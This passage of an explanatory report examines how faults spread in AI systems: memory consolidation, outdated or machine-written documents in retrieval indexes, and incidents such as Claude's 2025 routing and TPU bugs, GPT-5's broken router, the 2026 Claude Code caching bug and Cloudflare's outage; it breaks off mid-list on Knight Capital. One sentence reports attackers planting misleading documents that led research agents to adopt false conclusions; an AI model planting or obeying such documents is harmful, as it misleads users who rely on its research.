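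Agents often do better with lessons than with no memory. In one of Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 79% with lessons from a method called ACE and 90% with all the raw records. On the app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, 74% with ACE and 66% with all the records. A company that compared its assistant only with a version without memory might reasonably conclude that the lessons were working, and miss a later decline.

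Repeated consolidation can also correct a mistake. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato in ALFWorld. After the agent found such objects in later episodes, consolidation revised its memory to attribute the earlier failures to the cost of searching. In the same run, a lesson about using a desk lamp gained support from different tasks while details of individual episodes faded. Like the episode with the pot, these examples were selected, so they show that consolidation can work as intended but not how often it does.

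When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw examples and writing lessons, the agents kept mostly raw examples and generally did better than agents that had to consolidate examples into lessons at every step. Agents that could only keep or delete raw examples did just as well, so the lessons added little over the test's 400 steps. A company that keeps its records for years would have to discard some or rely more on lessons, and the test was too short to show which would do less harm.

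## When does a retrieval error stay with one question, and when does it spread?

An agent writes its own memory, but people write most of the documents in a company's retrieval index. A wrong answer usually leaves those documents unchanged, so many retrieval errors affect only the question that exposed them. Others affect every question on a subject, or every search. If the company adds the assistant's own writing to the index, one error can also lead to more faulty documents.

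Before any search, software cuts the documents into passages and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages, either by their embeddings, as in agent memory, or by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. The model then answers from the top few passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### How far a fault reaches

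In the table, the service again receives 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them concern one supplier. These numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | Example | Wrong answers per day | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor match on one query | The buyer asks about a "bill", the contract says "remittance", and the search fetches another supplier's terms | A few, from buyers who use that wording | Rewording the question |
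| False or outdated document | The index still holds the contract with the 60-day term | Up to 100 | Replacing the document |
| Faulty ranking | A new retriever misses the right passage for 2% of queries | Up to 2,000 | Correcting the retriever |
| Generated text in the index | The assistant's supplier overview repeats "60 days", and the company indexes it | Up to 100, for as long as any copy remains | Removing the overview and every text that drew on it |

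A poor match can easily cause a wrong answer, but it doesn't change the index. For example, when Jiang and colleagues kept the right entry out of the context, the entry was still in memory for the next search.

Ranking can be faulty even when all the documents are good. Embeddings from two different models generally aren't comparable, so if a company encodes questions with a new model but keeps the passages' old embeddings, its searches will return more or less arbitrary passages. People would probably notice that within hours, but a retriever that only slightly favours the wrong passages could stay in use for months.

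### What one outdated passage does

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often models follow an outdated document in their context. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform policy had changed. They first asked models about these cases without any documents. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one genuine but outdated document added.

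The document alone turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A company may well give this instruction because it wants answers from its own files rather than from the model's training. Stronger models were also affected. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

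Models correctly followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but they couldn't identify when a document no longer applied. In 50 cases, models received the same document with a current date set either before or after the guidance changed, and the date alone made little difference. But when the prompt included the date the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. For the purchasing assistant, a note that the old contract ended on 1 March would probably help more than the contract's signing date.

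Attackers can exploit the same trust by planting documents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single misleading document raised the average rate at which research agents adopted a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

### When a good passage protects the answer

Most searches return several passages, and models often ignore a bad one when better ones are present. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and added up to 20 machine-written documents per question, in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors. When BM25, a keyword-based method, ranked the results, these documents filled between 14% and 24% of the places in the top ten but made up at most 0.5% of the answering model's citations. Accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. When a language model ranked the results, almost none of the misleading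 documents reached the top ten.

This may overstate the protection. The documents began as clickbait, which could have made them easier to reject than an outdated contract that looks just like a current one. A judge also found that 38% of the documents still agreed with the right answer.

Passages that merely resemble the question seem to do less harm than passages that answer it wrongly. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the merely similar passages made no difference, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites experiments in which a single irrelevant passage cut accuracy by up to 30%.

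In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of unrelated and obsolete passages. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the context held the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an obsolete version of the fact, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

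Many of the obsolete statements were true in the real world, while the newer ones were invented. For instance, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The models' training therefore favoured the obsolete answer. Something similar happens when a public fact changes after training. But a model has no prior knowledge of a private contract, so the effect there could be smaller.

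In another test, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned about 34 statements instead of 4, even though the results always included the newest statement.

A good page in the search results also does little to prevent an error if the model never opens it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its series, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had become CEO five months earlier. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

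To compare models, the researchers gave them the same search results for facts that had changed after their training, and always made a page with the current answer available. When a model opened no page, 6.4% of its answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when it opened and cited one. The models decided when to open pages, so the two groups of questions may also have differed. A more direct test used 50 outdated sports claims. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page itself and none when the page was already in its prompt. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

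A system can also try to rank current documents above outdated ones. When Ahmed and colleagues did this using the documents' dates, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could raise the ranking of outdated documents. In such a system, an error in the index's date labels would affect many subjects at once.

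### Retrievers that prefer machine-written text

The best-studied fault in ranking is source bias, a preference for machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues named it in 2024. They put human-written passages and Llama 2's rewrites of them in one collection and found that retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher.

Later work only partly confirmed this. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with three retrievers, but all three had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Retrievers without such training had no consistent preference, and one of these, E5, strongly favoured machine-written text on scientific claims and human-written text on general questions.

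Another retriever, Contriever, favoured human-written text on both until it was trained on MS MARCO. On the scientific claims, its top result before that training was a correct human-written passage for 27.7% of queries and a correct machine-written one for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight varied. For example, GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12. A company would therefore have to test its own retriever to know which kind of text it favours.

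The cause is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model. A retriever could therefore learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance and favor machine-written text, which is also more predictable. But the correlation between predictability and retrieval scores was tiny, and Xion and Nejdl's own test of this explanation gave results close to chance.

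If both versions of a passage have the same content, the bias doesn't make the answer wrong. It matters more when the machine-written version contains a mistake, or when such texts accumulate.

### When answers become sources

If the company indexes its assistant's answers, a mistake can spread through the index just as it can through memory. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated this process for ten rounds, using 200 questions from each of four datasets. In each round, language models answered the questions and the researchers added the answers to the index. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is less surprising given that the first round added five texts per question, a rate that would produce 50 after ten rounds, each written to answer that very question.

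The share of questions with a right answer in the top five results fell by about 20% on two of the datasets, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. By the tenth round, the top results nearly always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never for those they got wrong. Fewer than 1% of answers changed between rounds. The errors stayed with their original questions but became harder to correct, because text that repeated them had displaced the evidence against them.

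Yu and colleagues found similar stability with newer models and well-made machine-written articles. When these articles made up 67% of the documents, they took about 80% of the top-ten places, while accuracy stayed at around 68–70%. The rankers' preference for them may have been justified, since 67% of the articles agreed with the right answer, compared with 52% of the original web pages. The articles were also generated only from the original pages, so the experiment shows machine-written text displacing those pages but not a full loop in which it becomes source material for more articles.

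*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated what happens when a model's answers are added to the collection it searches. In each round of the most realistic simulation, a model answered a question ten times from search results, and the researchers turned one answer into an article and added it to the collection. They used 742 questions, such as which streamers or restaurants are best. All ten answers named the same things for 7% of the questions at the start and 74% after up to 30 rounds. Without the added articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

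The models relied heavily on articles based on their own answers. When one such article appeared among the original pages, the model cited it 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Quality explains only part of this difference, because among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the rest 13.3%.

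The lost variety shows how a chance variation in an output can become a lasting feature of the system, though it isn't an error in itself, because these questions have no single right answer. In one run, a streamer went from appearing in half the answers to appearing in all of them, while another popular streamer disappeared. When the researchers repeated the run, different names remained.

None of these experiments gives a realistic value of the reproduction factor, g. The researchers added machine-written text in every round, but a company or website might publish few of its assistant's answers, and people would keep writing new documents. The researchers also kept the retrievers fixed, although a real ranker may learn from users' clicks. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, don't claim that such a collapse is already happening. According to an AI detector, 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT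 cited for their questions in June 2026 were at least partly machine-written, but Druck and Smith couldn't tell how many were based on ChatGPT's own answers.

### Glue on pizza

An error in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers placed above search results, returned through news coverage of the error itself. In May 2024 an overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* quotes 404 Media's report that the advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment. At that point the comment was an ordinary false document in the index.

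In June, developer Colin McMillen searched for how much glue to add to pizza. 9to5Google reports that the overview again gave an amount, this time drawing on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result, and Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, identifies the cited source as a Business Insider article.

The case is real but small, because the question already assumed that glue belongs on pizza, and few people would have asked it if they hadn't read the story. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared, and 9to5Google also concluded that Google had switched the overview off for that query. This stopped the answer, but the articles stayed online.

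Druck and Smith suggest filtering machine-written pages out of search results, though they warn that detectors make mistakes and that people may repeat a model's answer in their own words. Such a filter probably wouldn't have stopped the glue advice, because that advice came from a Reddit user's comment and a news article.

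## What have faults in routing, caching and configuration done in real deployments?

A fault in a router, a cache or a setting can affect a wider range of requests than an outdated contract, because these parts handle requests on every subject. Most of the public evidence on such faults comes from the companies that run the services, because outsiders usually can't see which path a request took.

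Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how differently these faults can behave. We can't tell from them how common the faults are, because companies mostly write about a fault after they have found it and many users have complained. If a fault made one answer in a thousand slightly worse and nobody traced it, no report would mention it. The companies also have reputations to protect, and outsiders can check only parts of what they publish.

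### Claude on the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer a million-token context window for Claude Sonnet 4 and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August a routing bug started sending some short requests to those servers, where the model gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

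The share of misrouted requests stayed low for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. If traffic was steady and the share averaged more than 3.2% over the final six days, those days produced more misrouted requests than the previous 24.

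How likely a customer was to be affected by the misrouting depended on how they reached the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. But Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. These figures measure only misrouting, and the company didn't publish how many of the answers were wrong or how much worse they were than usual.

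### What sticky routing changes

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Stickiness doesn't necessarily change the total number of misrouted requests, but it changes which users they affect.

Suppose a session consists of 20 requests. If the router misdirects each request independently with probability 0.8%, about 15% of sessions (1 − 0.992²⁰) contain at least one misrouted request, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. If the routing is fully sticky, so that the first request determines the server for the whole session, only 0.8% of sessions are affected, but all 20 of their requests go to the wrong server. The table shows both cases for 1,000 sessions, first at the initial rate and then at the rate in the worst hour.

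| Misrouting | Misrouted requests | Sessions affected | Average per affected session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, independent | 160 | 148 | 1.1 |
| 0.8%, fully sticky | 160 | 8 | 20 |
| 16%, independent | 3,200 | 969 | 3.3 |
| 16%, fully sticky | 3,200 | 160 | 20 |

Claude's routing was somewhere between these extremes. The 30% figure suggests that stickiness mattered. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 44 requests, and a 98% chance after 500. A coding agent can easily make hundreds of requests in a month, so independent misrouting would probably have affected almost every user. This check is rough because Anthropic didn't publish the misrouting rate for Claude Code alone, and some Claude Code users would have been using other models.

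Concentrated errors are also harder to recover from. If a badly configured server produces one answer in a session and good servers produce the next 19, the model has a chance to notice the mistake and repair it. In a fully sticky session, the faulty server also produces any attempted repair. Asking again in the same session doesn't help much, but a new session would probably start on a correctly configured server.

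Stickiness also makes users disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the fully sticky case at 0.8%, 992 out of 1,000 sessions are normal, and the people in them see nothing to support complaints from users in the other eight.

### Three bugs at once

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One was a wrong setting on some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

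An earlier workaround had hidden the other bug. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random from the more likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing on TPUs, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With some combinations of settings, that method returned completely wrong results.

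This fault was permanent, but whether its symptoms appeared could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

For about a week, Sonnet 4 may have had all three bugs at once, although Anthropic never managed to reproduce the token-selection bug on that model. McAllister writes that each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation and didn't point to any single cause.

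The routing bug would also have been hard to see in averages. Suppose 5% of answers are bad on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, a change that few tests could detect. Even with 16% misrouted, it rises only to 5.8%. But a user whose sticky session is on a wrong server gets bad answers twice as often as usual.

Users were the first to notice the decline. Some complained in early August, and by late August developers were posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic had secretly changed the model or was limiting its quality to save resources, which the company denies. Anthropic's own evaluations hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also often couldn't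 examine the answers people were complaining about, because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic made the repairs in stages. It reversed the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but didn't do so for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing that complaints about that model were consistent with the same bug. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the routing bug as resolved on 9 September, but the fix reached the last platform, Bedrock, by 18 September. The engineers eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

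Outside engineers were mostly sympathetic, but some criticized the testing. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn observes that the published test for the token-selection bug only printed its results, so it could not fail automatically if the bug came back.

### GPT-5's broken switcher

A month before those repairs, OpenAI had a routing failure that lasted less than a day. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and slower ones that reason before they answer. Many users assumed that they were getting one new model.

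GPT-5's router failed on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day", so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* explains that some questions that needed the reasoning model never reached it. Users posted examples of simple mistakes it made in mathematics and geography, and critics took the disappointing launch as evidence that AI progress was slowing. ChatGPT didn't then make clear which model had produced an answer, so users could hardly tell whether a bad answer came from a poor model or from the router choosing the wrong one.

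OpenAI repaired the router, and Altman promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the failure had little lasting effect. The reasoning model had been working all along, and once questions reached it again, there were no faulty records to clean up. A bad answer could remain in an open chat or in a document someone had copied it into, but the router itself didn't carry its earlier mistakes into later requests.

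The repair may not account for all of the recovery. In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said that OpenAI was also changing the router's rule for when to use the reasoning model, doubling usage limits for paying subscribers and making it easier to choose the reasoning model by hand. Any of these changes could have made GPT-5 seem better.

The failure also didn't explain all the complaints. Axios notes that the fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, and a working router would still have sent many questions to it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that he suspected the system might also send parts of one question to different models and combine answers that subtly contradicted each other, though he couldn't confirm this. OpenAI didn't publish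 the cause of the failure or the share of questions it affected, so this is the least documented of the four incidents.

### Claude Code forgets its reasons

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the agent had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings, including a caching bug.

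When Claude reasons about a task, the harness normally keeps the reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see on later turns why it made its earlier edits. Processing a long history again for every request would be slow and expensive, so a cache stores the part that the system has already processed. If a session is inactive for long enough, the cache drops that part to make room, and the system has to process the whole history again at the next request.

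On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to make this next request cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would remove the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. What happened was this:

1. The user returned after an hour, and the harness removed all but the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
2. At the next turn, the instruction to remove reasoning was still active, so the harness again kept only the latest block.
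3. This continued at every turn until the user ended the process. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

The purchasing assistant might hold back an invoice because the amount doesn't match the order. A few turns later, it could still see that it had held the invoice but not why, and it might well release the payment. Claude Code users described an agent that was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

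Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected, a symptom that seemed unrelated to forgetting. A prompt cache can reuse earlier work only if the start of the conversation is unchanged, and the harness kept changing it. Requests therefore kept missing the cache, and a change meant to save tokens probably wasted them.

Within an affected session, the harm came from both accumulation and chaining. The harness removed reasoning again at every turn, and if Claude made a poor edit because it had forgotten an earlier decision, later turns built on that edit. Starting a new session stopped the problem until after the next idle hour.

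### Why nobody caught it

The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts a session, gives it a task and checks the result would never trigger it.

Engineers looking for the bug had trouble reproducing it because of two unrelated experiments. One changed message queuing on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, including those running the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and the fix came on 10 April.

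Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its own review tool. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. The bug arose from the interaction between the harness, the interface to the model and the reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic already knew the code was faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on ordinary changes.

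### How two other changes blurred the picture

On 4 March, before the caching bug existed, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. The company had tested the setting and accepted a slight loss of quality, and it told users in the program about the change. It then added reminders that users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the decision a mistake and reversed it on 7 April.

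On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | Word limits |
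|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

A user's experience depended on the date, the model, the effort setting and whether they took long breaks. Someone who had switched back to high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, and two of the three faults entered the product while it was still investigating.

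Overlapping faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose a product normally gets 100 complaints a day, give or take about 10, and two faults add 10 each. Fixing one lowers the average from 120 to 110, a drop about the size of the normal daily variation. An engineer who undoes a faulty change and sees that complaints are still high may wrongly conclude that the change was harmless.

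Some independent evidence supports Anthropic's account. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and was reasoning less. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms closely match the three causes, though the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit.

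Other users were less satisfied. InfoQ reports that one user found the word limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them, and another suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to cut costs rather than reduce delays. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its postmortem had documented the causes in full. The public record doesn't settle either dispute.

Reddit users also raised a routing question that the postmortem doesn't address. Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in detailed logs. One commenter pointed out that a person watching can correct a drop in quality, but in an automated pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

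### Cloudflare's oversized file

The Cloudflare incident on 18 November 2025 involved a machine learning model, though not a language model. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and the model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. It relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to make this prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network so that it can react quickly to new kinds of bots.

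At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list (Cloudflare, 2025). The change let database users see details of some underlying tables that had been hidden. The query that built the feature file looked up all the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicates. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 features, and about 60 were normally in use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed because it had no way of handling the error. From 11:28, visitors to many websites saw error pages.

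An automated test detected the trouble within three minutes, but finding its cause took about two hours, mainly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. So every five minutes, the whole network received either a good file or a bad one.

If the query ran on a random part of the database each time, the chance of a bad file would equal f, the share of the database that had been updated. The chance of switching between a good and a bad file from one run to the next would be 2f(1 − f). With half the database updated, the network would switch between working and failing every 10 minutes on average. Switches would become rarer as f approached 1, and at Cloudflare the failure did become constant once every part produced the bad file.

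An internal fault rarely comes and goes like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Large attacks on other targets had been in the news. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down at the same time by coincidence, which made some of the team think an attacker was targeting both.

The engineers first tried to repair Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the broken traffic software. At 13:05 they let it bypass that software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause, and at 14:30 they sent out an earlier version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that the chief executive published a detailed report within hours of the recovery.

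The same file didn't crash machines that still ran an older version of the traffic software, but it made them give every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors. If all of Cloudflare's machines had run the older software, no wave of error pages would have set off an alarm, and the fault might have lasted longer.

### Share, delay and what remained

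The table compares the four faults. It includes only the routing bug from the 2025 Claude incident and only the caching bug from the 2026 one.

| Fault | Share affected | Detection delay | Entry to main repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Three to four weeks | 30 days | Work based on poor answers |
| GPT-5 switcher | Not published | Less than a day | Part of a day | Little |
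| Claude Code caching | Sessions after an idle hour, number not published | One to two weeks | 15 days | Code written in those sessions |
| Cloudflare feature file | Most core traffic | 2.5 hours | 3.4 hours | Backlogs for 2.6 hours |

The faults that most people noticed at once ended soonest, although four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. Over its first 24 days, while its rate was still low, the Claude routing bug misdirected the equivalent of 19% of one day's Sonnet 4 requests. A complete outage would have needed about 4.6 hours to affect as many, which is longer than the main part of Cloudflare's outage. The harm per request differed, because a Cloudflare visitor got no page, while a misrouted Claude user got an answer that may still have been good enough.

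Cloudflare could clear its remaining problems through ordinary operations. After the repair, a surge of login attempts overloaded its control panel between 14:40 and 15:30, and staff restarted other services until 17:06. No faulty file was left in use, and nobody had to reverse anything the system had done. People would have to do that after a fault like the one in the trading firm Knight Capital's order router, which sent real orders to the market.

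Claude Code is closer to that case, because it edits files. Repairing the harness on 10 April stopped it from discarding more reasoning, but didn't change the code Claude had already written without that reasoning. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which made up for some wasted tokens. To find the poor edits, developers would have had to work out which of their sessions since 26 March had been idle for an hour, then review what Claude did after the idle period.

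## Why do faults reach systems nobody knew were connected?

The developers whose code suffered from the Claude Code bug knew that they were using Claude Code, but a fault can also harm people who don't know that they depend on the faulty part. Suppose the purchasing assistant logs every answer, and someone in the finance department builds a cash forecast that takes payment deadlines from the log. When the assistant starts answering "60 days", the forecast goes wrong too. The engineers who run the assistant have never heard of the forecast, so when they replace the outdated contract, they have no reason to tell the finance department.

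People usually build such connections to save time. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" for the extra work a software team faces later if it takes shortcuts and puts off tidying them up. Like a loan, a shortcut can still be worth taking. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning systems build up this debt in ways that are hard to see, because much of it is in the connections between parts. The researchers, all at Google, drew on experience with models for jobs such as filtering spam, and they didn't measure how common each problem was.

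### Consumers that nobody declared

Sculley and colleagues would call the cash forecast an undeclared consumer, a system that uses another system's output without the knowledge of that other system's owners. The forecast widens the share affected, because the fault now does harm that the engineers don't count. It also lengthens the detection delay, because whoever notices an odd forecast may not know where the number came from. Programmers have tools that trace which pieces of code depend on each other, but similar tools for data are much rarer. If the finance department had needed permission to read the log, the request would at least have left a record of the connection.

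The forecast also has an unstable data dependency, meaning its input can change without warning. Even an improvement to the input can make the forecast worse. Suppose the assistant has always given deadlines that are five days too late, and the forecasting model has learned from past payments to allow for this. If the engineers correct the assistant, the forecast will be five days too early. The finance department could use a frozen copy of the data until it had tested the new version, but the copy would gradually go out of date.

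Sometimes a team deliberately builds a correction for another model's errors. For example, a model might predict delivery dates that are two days too early for foreign orders. A second team trains a small model to correct those predictions, and a third team adds another correction for orders that come by sea, creating a correction cascade. Improving the first model then makes the final predictions worse until the other teams retrain their models. The original error can therefore survive long after people have found it, because each team gets better results by leaving it alone.

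### Changing anything changes everything

A machine learning model weighs its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much all the others count. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The same principle applies to settings and training data.

Models can also become entangled with each other. Suppose three models vote on each contract question, each is wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Engineers then replace the first model with a better one that is wrong on only 8% of questions, but the second model gets all of those questions wrong too. The majority is now wrong 8.2% of the time. A test of the new model alone would show only the improvement.

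Something similar happens when a company replaces a language model with its successor. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times per model. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it was reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each. These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time.

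The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. A buyer reading the answers might never notice the change, but a program that reads them from a log and requires an exact format could fail. The damage may therefore appear first in a system the engineers don't know about.

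The problem may be shrinking in some uses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Newer versions still lost some of the abilities of earlier ones, but the losses generally became smaller as the models matured. The losses also depended heavily on the prompt, so two companies could make the same upgrade and get quite different results.

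### Settings and abandoned code

Sculley and colleagues write that a mature machine learning system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that any line can contain a mistake. In their example, a system logged one input incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, and another input doesn't exist before 7 October. An engineer who picks the wrong dates for training data gets no error message, only a slightly worse model. The mistake takes a long time to detect because nothing breaks and teams often don't test their settings. Cloudflare's oversized feature file came from a similar unwritten assumption about which tables would be visible to a query.

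Abandoned code can stay hidden even longer. Engineers often try out a new method by adding it to the live program behind a switch, then lose interest and leave it there. Ten such switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody tests them all. Code that never runs produces no errors for anyone to notice. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of the danger.

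### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, was conventional software that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

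The fault took nine years to put together:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on the router's servers, where it could still run.
- In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. They didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
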